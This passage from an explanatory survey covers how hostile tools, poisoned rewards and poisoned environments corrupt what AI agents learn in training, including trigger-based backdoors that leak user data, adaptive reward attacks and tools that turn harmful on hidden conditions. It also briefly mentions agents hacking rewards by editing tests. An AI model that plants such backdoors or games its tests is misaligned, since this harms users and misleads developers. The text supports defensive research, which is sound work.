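# Hostile tools that corrupt what an AI agent learns

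## How agents learn from tool output and what a hostile tool can change

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by acting, reading what comes back, and acting again. Most agents today consist of a large language model connected to tools. A tool is any program or service that the agent calls and whose output it reads, such as a search engine, a test runner or a database. Developers train agents on what happens when the agents call their tools, so whoever controls a tool has some influence over what the agent learns.

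A hostile tool is one that an attacker has built or taken over so that it returns false or harmful output. When a deployed agent calls such a tool, the damage usually ends with the task. When an agent in training calls it, the false output can enter the learning signal, which is everything that determines how training changes the model: the rewards, the traces the model imitates and the observations it acts on. The agent may then learn the wrong behaviour and keep it after the developer removes the tool.

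Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An attacker can also make a learner pick up a different behaviour by changing its rewards (reward poisoning) or how its environment responds, including tool outputs (environment poisoning). A hostile tool can do any of these, depending on where it is used in the training process.

### The training loop

Suppose a company trains a coding agent. Each task is an unfinished program with a request, such as to make it read dates in several formats. The agent has two tools. A package-lookup tool takes a description of a need and returns the names of software packages that might meet it, with notes on their use. A test runner runs the program against a set of tests and reports which ones pass.

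In one attempt, the model writes some reasoning and then a query for the lookup tool. The training system runs the query and adds the result to the text the model is reading. The model then writes code that imports one of the packages, calls the test runner, reads the failures, makes repairs and submits. A verifier, the program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded, sets the reward, say 1 for success and 0 for failure. Here the verifier is the test runner, which checks the submitted code one last time. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the failed ones less likely. The loop then repeats with the updated model. Researchers call this process reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when an automatic verifier sets the reward.

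A trace is the record of one attempt at a task. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) represents a trace as a list of pairs, each containing an observation and the action the agent took in response, and counts tool outputs, web pages and instructions as observations. A trace that the model being trained produces itself is also called a rollout.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a search agent with the same structure to answer factual questions. The model writes until it completes a search request. The system then extracts the query, fetches three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, inserts them into the running text and lets the model continue, until it gives a final answer or has taken four actions. The verifier rewards only a final answer that exactly matches the known one, regardless of the quality of the reasoning or the queries. Even with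 this sparse reward, a trained model of 7 billion parameters gave the exact answer 43.1% of the time, averaged over seven question-answering datasets, compared with 30.4% for a model of the same family and size that received retrieved passages without the training.

### How a reward becomes a change in the model

A reward of 1 carries little information on its own. On an easy task nearly every attempt earns it, and on a hard one a single success is worth studying. Older methods dealt with this by training a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO): the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the others. The score is the attempt's advantage:

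advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

In *OR Else* (2026), a positive advantage means an attempt scored above its group's mean, and a negative advantage means it scored below. The sign determines whether training makes the attempt more or less likely, and the size determines how strongly.

If two of eight attempts at the date-reading task pass the tests, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The two correct attempts are 0.75 above the mean and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) ÷ 8 = 0.1875. The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. Before rounding, the eight advantages sum to zero.

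These figures use a standard deviation computed by dividing by the full group size of eight, as in *PearlVLA* (2026), a paper on robot control. Dividing by seven would give +1.62 and −0.54 instead, but would not affect anything below.

When rewards are simply right or wrong, as in the case *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) describes, the advantages depend only on the share of correct attempts. If that share is q, a correct attempt gets √((1−q)/q) and a wrong one gets −√(q/(1−q)). A single success in eight attempts would get +2.65, while each of seven successes in eight would get only +0.38. Training therefore reinforces rare successes most strongly, which matters when one was wrongly scored as correct. If all eight attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

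In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. If a coding attempt has an advantage of +1.73, training raises the probability of the lookup query, the choice of package, the comments and the repair, because the algorithm has no information about which of them earned the reward. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step separately, which assigns credit more precisely but needs a scorer that can judge single steps. Two other terms in the GRPO objective limit how far training moves the model. One caps the gain from changing a token's probability in a single update, and the other penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. A single corrupted attempt should therefore move the model only slightly, but a false output that recurs over many tasks can move it further.

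### Four routes from tool output to learned behaviour

The lookup tool's output can change the agent because the agent acts on it. Suppose the tool returns the name of a package that an attacker controls. If the package is broken, the tests fail, the attempts that used it receive negative advantages, and the model becomes less likely to follow the tool's suggestions, or to consult the tool at all. If the package reads dates correctly but also does something the attacker wants, the tests pass, because the verifier is working properly but wasn't designed to check for the added behavior. Training then reinforces the decision to install the package.

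The discouraging effect may appear even in training without an attack. Jin and colleagues varied the number of passages that their search engine returned. The average score was 0.431 with three passages, 0.400 with five and 0.375 with one. They suspect that a single passage often misses the needed fact, and that the fourth and fifth bring in poorly matched text, which teaches the model that retrieved material is often unhelpful or misleading. Their experiment did not test whether the model learned this or whether bad passages simply confused it at test time.

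A hostile test runner can corrupt learning in a different way, because its output sets the reward. A false pass changes a wrong attempt's advantage from −0.58 to a positive number, so training reinforces every token in that attempt. Several groups measured the practical effect of this corruption in 2025 and 2026. The false verdict goes straight to the training algorithm, so it affects learning even if the agent never reads it or acts on it. It also shifts the mean and spread of the group's rewards, which changes the advantages of the other seven attempts at the task.

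Third, the tool's output can enter a trace that a model later imitates. Developers often have a strong "teacher" model work through many tasks and then train a cheaper "student" on the resulting traces. This method, supervised fine-tuning, uses no comparison group or negative scores. *DeepSeekMath* compares training methods in a scheme where supervised fine-tuning gives every example a weight of 1, so the student is trained to copy a bad action as strongly as a good one. A false answer from the lookup tool needs to mislead only the teacher, because the student copies what the teacher did next and may never call the tool itself. Developers can discard traces that fail a check, but this helps only if the check catches the bad action. A trace whose program installs a harmful package and still passes its tests would stay in the training data. Boisvert and colleagues planted lasting misbehaviour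 in agents through traces used for fine-tuning.

Some agents also keep notes. They write down a lesson after a task, and before a later task they read the notes that seem relevant. A false answer from the lookup tool can become a note recommending the attacker's package for all work with dates. The note doesn't change the model's weights, but it changes the agent's behavior on every task for which the agent retrieves it. This is easier to correct than the other routes, because a developer who finds the note can delete it, while a single habit in a model's weights is harder to find and remove. But if the developer later trains a model on traces in which the agent followed the note, the lesson enters that model's weights.

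One tool can serve several routes. In the coding example, the test runner's reports are observations while the agent works and become the reward when it submits. An attacker who took over the test runner could therefore both mislead the agent about its progress and misreport the result to the training algorithm.

### Keeping the tool's text out of the loss

A rollout contains both tokens that the model wrote and tokens that the training system inserted from a tool. How training treats the tool's tokens affects what a hostile tool can achieve. The training algorithm reduces a quantity called the loss, which it computes token by token. If it treated all tokens alike, a successful attempt would teach the search agent to generate the Wikipedia passages it had retrieved, as though it had chosen those words itself.

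Jin and colleagues prevent this with a mask that assigns 1 to every token the model wrote and 0 to every retrieved token, so that only the model's own tokens count towards the loss. They also leave retrieved tokens out of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. They say they did this to avoid "unintended learning dynamics" and stabilise training; they did not design the mask to stop attackers. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it, and did better with the mask on all seven datasets. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.303 with the mask and 0.262 without it, but did slightly better without the mask on two of the seven. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the same rule for tool output in general and warns that the rule is simple but easy to get wrong in code.

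The mask only stops the model from learning to reproduce a hostile tool's text. The model still learns what to do after reading that text, because the loss for each token it writes depends on the token's probability given everything that came before, including the tool's output.

In the coding example, suppose the lookup tool returns a sentence recommending the attacker's package. The model then writes a line that imports the package, and the tests pass. The mask removes the tool's sentence from the loss but keeps the import line, which has an advantage of +1.73, so training makes the model more likely to write that line after reading such a recommendation. The effect may partly carry over to similar tasks where the tool makes no such recommendation, because the same weights produce the code in both cases, but experiments would have to measure how much. The false sentence can also enter the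 loss if the model repeats it in its own reasoning, because the repeated words are then the model's tokens and the mask marks them 1.

The guess about unhelpful passages in *Search-R1* fits this account. If it is right, the passages affected how readily the model used what it retrieved, even though the mask was on in those runs.

Masking is also not universal. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) confirm that supervised fine-tuning normally leaves observations out of the loss, but argue for including them. Their method, ActObs, trains the model to predict the terminal's output as well as the agent's commands, on the theory that a model that can predict a command's result will choose better commands. They fine-tuned models on 50,000 traces of command-line work, then trained them further with GRPO. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the single-attempt success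 rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, was 7.2% with ActObs and 5.6% with the usual masking. With ActObs, an 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse in single attempts (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more of the tasks at least once in 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%).

*ECHO* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. It keeps the GRPO loss on the agent's own tokens and adds a second loss for predicting the terminal's output. The second loss has a small weight. Zhang and colleagues set the weight to 0.05 when they used ECHO, and *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026), which compares ECHO with its own method, set it to 0.01.

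These results need not contradict *Search-R1*. Removing the mask there applied the reward-weighted update to text the model had no control over, whereas ActObs and ECHO only train the model to predict that text, whatever reward the attempt earned. This is worse for security because false tool output becomes a direct target of training under either method. Under ECHO this happens even in failed attempts, because the second loss does not depend on the advantage. Observations made up about 45% of the tokens in the ActObs training traces, so a hostile tool could supply a large share of the training text. Both methods aim to improve capability, and the danger is inferred from their loss functions rather than measured. It is still a reason not to assume that a given agent's training ignores what its tools write.

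### Who might control a tool, and what they want

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent find and call services that other parties run. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 kinds of attack on such systems by the component best placed to stop them, and includes several ways to control a tool's output. The operator of the server behind the tool can return anything. An attacker on the network can alter replies before they reach the agent. Someone can register a tool under a name close to that of a trusted one and receive calls meant for the original. A tool's owner can also change its behaviour in an update after it has worked properly for months and people have stopped checking it.

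Boisvert and colleagues also consider a weaker attacker, who controls only content that a sound tool passes on, such as a web page. For the coding agent, this could be anyone who can publish a package description. The lookup tool would work as intended, but the agent would still read the attacker's text.

None of these attackers needs inside knowledge of the training run. Boisvert and colleagues assume an attacker who understands the public interface, meaning the form in which the agent receives observations and the set of actions the system accepts. The attacker has no access to the weights, the training code's random seeds or the exact training run, and when working through the environment has no direct access to the dataset either. The attacker needs to know the interface because an action outside the accepted set produces an error, so teaching it to a model would be useless. This is a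 modest requirement, since many agent frameworks publish their interfaces or share a standard one. The attacker must also predict roughly how the teacher will react to the planted content.

Attackers differ more sharply in their access to rewards. An attacker who controls the coding agent's test runner sets the reward, while one who controls the lookup tool can influence it only by changing what the agent does, and in most setups cannot see it. Similarly, a hostile search engine in *Search-R1* could make the model fail more often but could not alter the comparison with the known answer. An attacker who controls only the lookup tool and wants the agent to adopt a particular package therefore has to supply one that passes the tests.

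Some attackers may want general damage, such as an agent that performs badly or a training run that wastes the developer's money. This takes little precision, but the developer will see the damage in the scores, even if the cause looks like a bug. Others may want the agent to learn a specific behaviour, such as always preferring one package. An agent can behave this way and still score well, though a reviewer reading a sample of its code might notice the pattern.

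A backdoor is harder to find. It is learned misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. Boisvert and colleagues define a backdoored model as one that behaves as the attacker wishes if the observation contains the trigger, and otherwise does the user's task as a normal agent would. They judge an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and its task success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes. The attacker needs both to be high. In their experiments, the harmful action was sending a user's private information to a server the attacker controlled, using a kind of tool call that deployed agents commonly make.

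A tool can also switch between normal and harmful behavior, which is easy to confuse with a backdoor in the model. *Trust No Tool* (2026) describes a test in which a tool behaves almost normally through most of an agent's task and turns harmful only when the final call meets a hidden condition. A developer who inspects the prompts and the tool's description beforehand may find nothing wrong. The harmful behavior in this test is in the tool, so disconnecting the tool removes it, but that would not remove a backdoor that training had put into the model's weights.

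### Related problems

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model will read, in the hope that the model obeys them. It usually affects one session, and its influence ends when the text is gone. Boisvert and colleagues name persistence through training as the key difference between poisoning and prompt injection, but the two often occur together. In their environment-poisoning attack, an injection misleads the teacher model while it produces traces, and training on those traces makes the student model more likely to repeat the teacher's action whenever similar text appears.

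Rostamzadeh and colleagues define "tool poisoning" as hiding malicious instructions in a tool's description, which the agent reads before it makes any call, so the tool need never run. They classify what a hostile tool returns after a call separately, as data tampering if the output is false but has a valid form, or as function return injection if it contains instructions. "Environment poisoning" also varies in meaning. *Trojan Horse* (2026), a paper on attacking coding agents through code repositories, uses it for malicious content that reaches an agent through retrieved documents or web pages, whether or not anyone trains on the result. Readers comparing results across papers have to check which of these an experiment measured, since a high success rate for malicious descriptions is no evidence about false output in training.

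Tools also return false output when no attacker is involved. A package index goes out of date, a search engine finds the wrong page, or a test passes on one run and fails on the next. The training algorithm treats these errors the same way as deliberate ones because it has no information about intent. Scattered errors push the model in many directions and partly cancel out, while an attacker can make every false output push the model in the same direction and can limit the false outputs to the few cases that matter. An accidental fault can have the same effect as an attack if it is systematic. For example, a test runner with a bug that always passes a certain kind of code teaches the agent to write that kind of code.

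Reward hacking is the most closely related problem. An agent hacks its reward when it finds a way to score well without doing the task, for instance by editing the tests so that they pass. This can happen without an attacker, because training reinforces whatever behavior exploits a weakness in the developer's verifier. With a hostile test runner, an attacker creates the weakness and chooses which behavior it rewards. Both problems can look the same in the training log, with rewards rising while code quality does not, so a developer who sees that pattern has to examine the tool as well as the agent.

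## Poisoned rewards and environments in classical reinforcement learning, from 2017

Most of the theory about corrupting a learner through its environment comes from work on much simpler agents than the coding agent above. These agents moved between a few states, played Atari games or controlled simulated robots. At that scale, researchers could calculate how much an attacker has to change and prove that some attacks must fail.

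### Three places to intervene

Reinforcement learning usually models the learner's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after an action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the learner looks for the policy that earns the most reward in the long run.

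An attacker can alter what the learner observes, the reward it receives, or the transition to the next state. In the coding example, a false report from the test runner alters what the agent observes while it works and the reward it receives once it submits. A lookup tool that leads the agent to install an attacker's package alters a transition, because the project now contains the attacker's code.

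A language model's state includes the text so far, so any tool reply it observes also changes its next state. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) treat conversational agents this way in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*. They take the conversation history as the agent's state, and list such agents among the cases where an attacker would more naturally change transitions than rewards.

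### Altered observations

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, attacked a deep Q-network (DQN) that was learning to play the video game Pong from screen images. A DQN is a neural network that estimates the Q-value of each action, which is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The network trains each estimate towards the sum of the reward it has just received and the highest Q-value it estimates for the next state. An attacker who alters the next observation can therefore change this target and what the network learns.

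The attacker could change any pixel by a limited amount but could not change the score, and did not know the network's weights. The attacker trained a copy of the learner on the same observations, found small changes that made the copy prefer the attacker's chosen action, and showed the changed images to the real learner. This works only if changes that fool one network also fool another. In a separate test, more than 70% of the changes that fooled one network also fooled another.

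The attacker wanted the agent to lose. An undisturbed agent needed about 1.5 million steps to win 51% of its games. The attacked agent's score soon fell below that of the undisturbed one, and it kept losing even though it received the correct reward for every lost point. However, Behzadan and Munir measured the score while the attacker was still altering the images, so their result doesn't show whether the agent had learned to lose or was only misreading the screen at each moment. It would keep losing after the attacker left only if it had learned to lose.

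*Execute Order 66* (2022) reports successful attacks that interfered far less with training. They made tiny changes to a very small fraction of the training states in two test domains and did not change the rewards.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

Rakhsha and colleagues put the attack into a form that allows exact answers. The attacker has a target policy and wants the learner to adopt it, while changing as little as possible to avoid notice. For an attack on rewards, the problem is:

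minimise ‖R̂ − R‖, subject to ρ(target, R̂) ≥ ρ(π, R̂) + ε for every other policy π

R is the true reward function and R̂ the poisoned one. ρ is a policy's average reward per step, and ε is the margin by which the target policy's average must exceed those of other policies. The double bars denote the size of the change, for instance the largest change to any single reward. An attacker who changes transitions solves the same problem with transition probabilities in place of rewards.

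Suppose a learner has one state and two actions, where A gives a reward of 1.0 and B gives 0.6, and an attacker wants it to choose B. If the attacker can shift each reward by at most d, their best option is to lower A to 1.0 − d and raise B to 0.6 + d. B looks better only if 0.6 + d > 1.0 − d, so d must exceed 0.2, half the gap between the two rewards. To make B win by a margin of 0.1, the attacker needs d = 0.25, which changes the rewards to 0.75 for A and 0.85 for B.

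The number of rival policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so two actions in each of 100 states give 2^100 policies. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker needs to compare the target policy with only the 100 policies that differ from it in a single state. If the target beats each of those by the required margin, it beats all the others too. For attacks on rewards, standard software can then solve the attacker's problem quickly, and a solution always exists because this setting doesn't limit how much the attacker may change a reward.

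Attacks on transitions can be impossible. If every action in every state gives the same reward, sending the learner to a different state doesn't change its total reward. In a simulation with four states and two actions, Rakhsha and colleagues found no transition attack that achieved a margin above 0.85, while reward attacks worked at every margin they tried. In an extended version, *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020), they let the attacker manipulate both rewards and transitions.

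These results assume that the attacker knows the true rewards and transition probabilities, and that the learner can reach every state under any policy. The attacker does not need to know which algorithm the learner uses, only that it finds good policies.

### Why the attack becomes cheap

A learner that improves by trial and error receives one reward at a time, so the attacker's total change grows with each reward they alter. In the two-action example, the attack that shifts both payoffs by 0.25 alters the reward by that amount at every step, even when the learner already does what the attacker wants. After 10,000 steps, the total change is 2,500.

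The attacker can instead leave B alone and lower A's reward by 0.5. The learner then sees 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, the same margin as before, and the attacker changes a reward only when the learner tries A. A competent learner tries the worse-looking action less and less often. Suppose it tries A 100 times in the first 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in the first million. The attacker's changes then total 50 after 10,000 steps and 500 after a million, so the average change per step falls from 0.005 to 0.0005.

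Rakhsha and colleagues prove this for any learner whose regret, the reward it has missed by not following the best policy from the start, grows more slowly than the number of steps. Both the share of steps on which such a learner departs from the target policy and the attacker's average cost shrink towards zero. In their simulations, the attacks that did not alter the target actions followed this pattern, while the total cost of the others grew in proportion to time.

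The saving is possible only if the attacker can make larger single changes and B's true reward is above 0. Lowering A's reward by 0.5 would exceed a cap of 0.25. If B's true reward were 0 and no reported reward could go below 0, the attacker could lower A's reward only until it equaled B's, and would have to add to B's reward every time the learner chose B.

An attack that takes little effort may still wear off after the attacker leaves. Suppose the learner has tried A 100 times at a poisoned payoff of 0.5 when the attacker leaves. If the learner keeps a plain average, A needs more than 25 tries at its true payoff to overtake B. The learner rarely tries A because it looks bad, but it will eventually make those tries unless it has stopped exploring.

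### What a limited attacker cannot do

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) asked how small the cap on each change to the reward must be to keep the learner safe. Their learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with one Q-value for every action in every state. The learner discounts future rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much.

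Zhang and colleagues prove that an attacker who can change each reward by at most Δ can shift the learner's Q-values by no more than Δ/(1 − γ) in the long run. Shifting every reward by Δ reaches this limit, because the effects add up as Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ and so on. The attacker can at most lower the best action's value by this amount and raise a rival's by the same amount, so the best action still ranks higher if twice the amount is smaller than the gap between their true Q-values. This guarantees that the learner ends up with the correct policy, whatever the attacker does, if Δ is below (1 − γ) × gap ÷ 2, using the smallest gap in any state.

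They also prove that an attack exists whenever Δ exceeds (1 + γ) × gap ÷ 2, where the gap is now the largest Q-value shortfall of the attacker's preferred action in the states the attacker cares about. In the two-action example with γ = 0, both formulas give 0.2. With γ = 0.9, and both actions leading back to the same state, the gap is still 0.4, but the certificate covers only caps below 0.02, and the theorem guarantees an attack only above 0.38. A constant shift of just over 0.2 still reverses the order here, so neither bound is tight, and the certificate is especially loose when γ is close to 1.

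The bounds were also loose in the experiments. In one, the learner walked along a chain of five states, where each move gave a reward of -0.1 and reaching the goal at the right end gave 1. The attacker wanted the learner to walk into the wall whenever it stood at the left end. The certificate covered caps below 0.0069 and the theorem guaranteed an attack above 0.132, but attacks also worked at 0.1.

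How fast an attack works depends on whether the attacker watches the learner. A non-adaptive attack fixes the false rewards in advance and relies on the learner reaching the relevant states by random exploration. With a cap of 0.2, one such attack left the learner off target for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps. An adaptive attack reads the learner's Q-table and uses false rewards to lead it to those states in turn. With a cap of 1, a hand-designed adaptive attack needed about 30 steps, and the best one found needed 13. In theory, an adaptive attack that targets only a few states needs time polynomial in the total number of states, while the bound for non-adaptive attacks is exponential. At a cap of 0.1, however, the adaptive attacks did no better than the non-adaptive ones.

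Zhang and colleagues conclude from the certificate that designers should make the reward gap between good and bad actions large. This helps against an attacker with a small cap, but not when two actions are equally good for the task and only the attacker cares which one the learner picks.

### Attacks through a second agent

The owner of a lookup tool can affect the reward only through the tool's replies. In *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023) study a similarly limited attacker, who controls a second agent, the peer, that shares an environment with the learner. The learner adapts to the peer's behaviour during training, and the attacker tries to keep that behaviour as close to normal as possible.

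A one-step example shows how much weaker this attacker is. The peer picks a or b. The learner picks a, b or nothing, and earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch and r for doing nothing, where r lies between 0 and 1. The peer normally picks a, so the learner should pick a too. The attacker wants the learner to do nothing. If the peer picks a with probability p, the learner earns p on average by picking a and 1 − p by picking b, and the larger of these is never below 0.5. So the attacker can succeed only if r is at least 0.5 plus the required margin, and only by making the peer unpredictable. An attacker who could edit rewards would raise r above 1.

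With tools, the attacker can make the useful options unreliable but cannot make a bad option good. This matches the package example, where the attacker had to supply a package that passed the tests.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such an attack exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. This offers little protection in practice, because typical cases may still be easy. The problem becomes easy when the peer's actions affect rewards but not transitions and the learner can reach every state. Their search algorithms also found working attacks in several small environments, including a warehouse where the learner ordered stock and the attacker controlled demand. Attacks were harder when the attacker controlled the peer only part of the time, and when the learner accepted a policy somewhat worse than the best.

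The attack in *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a hostile tool. Developers of game-playing agents often download a ready-made agent and train their own against it. In this attack, the downloaded agent plants a backdoor in the learner using only legal moves, with no access to the learner's rewards, observations or weights.

The hostile agent usually plays to win, but occasionally it makes a short sequence of moves that serves as the trigger. If the learner happens to respond with the moves the attacker wants, the hostile agent starts losing on purpose. The learner then earns points and learns to associate its response to the trigger with winning. Every reward is correct under the rules of the game. A tool could do much the same by giving its most helpful answers only after the agent has done what the attacker wants.

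Liu and colleagues measured the attack success rate in three Atari games, with a 3% chance of starting the trigger. They used two training algorithms, DQN and proximal policy optimization (PPO), and two kinds of network. The convolutional network (CNN) receives only the last ten frames, while the long short-term memory network (LSTM) also retains information from earlier frames.

| Game | PPO, CNN | PPO, LSTM | DQN, CNN | DQN, LSTM |
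|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% | 48.0% | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| Boxing | 35.0% | 91.3% | 33.8% | 86.5% |
| Surround | 67.3% | 83.2% | 53.4% | 84.4% |

The headline figure of over 90% comes from one of the twelve combinations. The LSTM was more vulnerable in every game. This is consistent with the mechanism, because the learner has to connect its response with a later reward. In the most vulnerable case, the learner's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when an opponent who knew the trigger devoted 30% of its moves to it. A rival method that directly built the learner's policy reached 93.6% in the same game, so the attack was only slightly less effective with far less access.

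The attacker may shape more of the training than the 3% that the paper describes as the share of corrupted data, because each trigger takes several steps and the deliberate losing adds more. The attack may also be easier to notice in training than the paper suggests. In Pong with PPO and a CNN, the learner scored 15.3 against a normal opponent after the attack, compared with 18.9 without it. With a 1% chance of triggering, the score was almost unchanged at 18.8, and the attack success rate was still 33.4%.

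The backdoor lasted after the hostile agent was gone. Liu and colleagues trained an attacked Surround player for another 128,000 steps against normal opponents, and the attack success rate fell only from 83.2% to 69.5%. Training against varied opponents from the start did not prevent the attack either. One practical obstacle they name is that the attacker must distribute some program code along with the network, because the hostile agent has to track its score and switch between behaviours. This would not hinder a hostile tool, because a tool is already a program.

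### When rewards cannot be poisoned

Rakhsha and colleagues showed that reward attacks always work if the attacker can change rewards without limit and the learner treats every state separately. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, find that some environments resist these attacks when the learner generalises across states. They study linear MDPs, in which a list of numbers called features describes each state and action, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of those features.

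When a learner estimates the value of actions from shared features, an attacker cannot always change the apparent value of one action without changing others. Suppose a learner chooses among a low, a medium and a high dose, and assumes that the payoff follows a straight line in the dose. A straight line is either flat or highest at one end, so an attacker cannot use false rewards to convince this learner that the medium dose is best.

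Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this into an exact test. They look for a false reward function, of the allowed linear form, that keeps the payoff of the target actions unchanged and makes them better than all other actions by the largest possible margin in every state the target policy visits. They find that margin with a convex program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably. If the margin is positive, an attacker can impose the target policy on any learner whose regret grows slowly, and the total change to the rewards also grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it is zero or negative, at least one standard learner resists every attack within that limit. When every state and action has its own feature, the test gives the same feasibility threshold as Zhang and colleagues found.

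The experiments applied the test to three simulated control tasks, using software that learns a linear description of each task. Repeated runs gave different descriptions, some of which the test labelled vulnerable and others robust. With 100 of each per task, attacks pushed the learner to the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable ones and 7% to 12% of the robust ones. The paper's conclusion claims that the test predicts attack success in the original environments, but its theory section warns that there may be no guarantee of this. The warning seems safer to rely on, since the same task could receive either label depending on the run.

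### A defence with a guarantee

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) describes a defence against attackers who change the rewards only as much as they need to make a learner adopt a target policy. Such an attack leaves a recognisable pattern, because the target policy outperforms the closest alternatives by exactly the margin the attacker requires. A learner that sees only the poisoned rewards can therefore identify every true reward function that the attack would have turned into them. It then picks the policy that does best in the worst case across those functions.

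In the two-action example, the learner sees payoffs of 0.75 for A and 0.85 for B. If it knows that the attacker uses a margin of 0.1, this gap is suspicious because it equals the margin. The smallest change, measured as straight-line distance, lowers A's payoff and raises B's by the same amount, so the true values must be 0.75 + x for A and 0.85 − x for B, for some x of zero or more. Choosing B more often than A could be arbitrarily bad, since x might be large. Choosing A more often earns slightly less than an even split if x is zero. The best worst-case policy is therefore to choose each half the time.

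With true rewards of 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B, this policy earns 0.8 per step. A learner without the defence would choose B and earn 0.6, while one with the true rewards would choose A and earn 1.0. The defence therefore recovers half the reward lost to the attack. If there had been no attack and B really were better, the defence would have reduced the reward by 0.05 per step.

Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defended policy scores at least as high under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. The learner can therefore calculate a lower bound on its performance without knowing the true rewards. In a four-state example, the defence raised the score from −0.42 to 0.03, where the best policy scored 0.34. (The figure's caption assigns −0.42 to the poisoned rewards, but the improvement it describes makes sense only if the number belongs to the true ones.) The bound can be low, and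 in some environments the defended policy can, in the worst case, do worse than the attacker's target policy. The guarantee also depends on the attacker having made exactly the smallest change. An attacker who lowered only A, as in the attack described above, would leave the true rewards off the learner's list.

### Which assumptions fail for language-model agents

The experiments above used no language models, and several of the theorems rest on conditions that tool-using agents do not meet. The certificate of Zhang and colleagues needs a finite table of states that the learner visits repeatedly. A language model's state is the text so far, which hardly ever repeats exactly, so a developer cannot look up the reward gap in each state. What the model learns from one text also changes its behaviour on others, so an attacker might need to corrupt fewer cases than with a table, or uncorrupted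 experience elsewhere might undo the damage. The features in a linear MDP capture some of this generalisation, but a coding task is unlikely to be linear.

Capping the size of each false reward gives little protection when the verifier outputs only 0 or 1, since a single false verdict already moves the reward by the full range. The important limit is on how often the attacker can falsify a verdict. The two-action example still works if the payoffs are pass rates. Suppose A always passes and B passes 60% of the time. If the attacker can turn a share f of all attempts with A into failures, and the same share of attempts with B into passes, B looks better once f exceeds 0.2. Experiments with corrupted verifiers in 2025 and 2026 measured how such errors affect real training runs.

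For a hostile lookup tool, the reward gap may be zero, because a package that passes the tests as often as the legitimate one earns the same reward. The certificate then covers no attack. GRPO can make this worse if the verifier gives fractional scores. Suppose seven of eight attempts score 1.00 and the attacker raises the eighth to 1.01. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which is tiny here, so the eighth attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as a single success among seven failures.

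The two learners also explore differently, which affects whether bad behaviour outlasts the hostile tool. The Q-learner takes a random action with a fixed probability, so it keeps testing A and can recover once the rewards are correct. A language model samples from its own probabilities, and training may have pushed the probability of A close to zero. Suppose a hostile test runner has trained a model to write a certain kind of wrong code, and then starts reporting results accurately. If all eight attempts at a task contain the wrong code, all eight fail, and the model learns nothing from equal rewards. The penalty for drifting from the reference model might pull it part of the way back. In the classical analysis, an attacker has to keep corrupting the rewards to sustain a behaviour that would otherwise earn nothing, but with a language model they might be able to stop once the behaviour dominates.

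A tool's owner sees little beyond the agent's calls, and so also knows less than most of the theory assumes. The attack by Liu and colleagues suggests that such limited knowledge is often enough, since their hostile agent worked out what the learner was doing from its moves alone. A test runner that receives every submission could likewise track how often the model already does what the attacker wants, and adjust its verdicts without seeing inside the model.

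The defence of Banihashem and colleagues is the hardest part of this work to apply to agents that use tools. It requires known transition probabilities and a precise measure of the distance between the poisoned and true rewards. No such measure exists for the distance between a false search result or package description and the honest one, so a developer cannot list the honest replies that an attacker might have started from.

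## Poisoned documents and human feedback in language models, from 2023

Attackers in the classical experiments changed a learner's surroundings and relied on the learner to find the target behaviour. Research on language models mostly began with a more direct attack, putting corrupted examples into a developer's training data. Much of this work is about how many corrupted examples the attacker needs.

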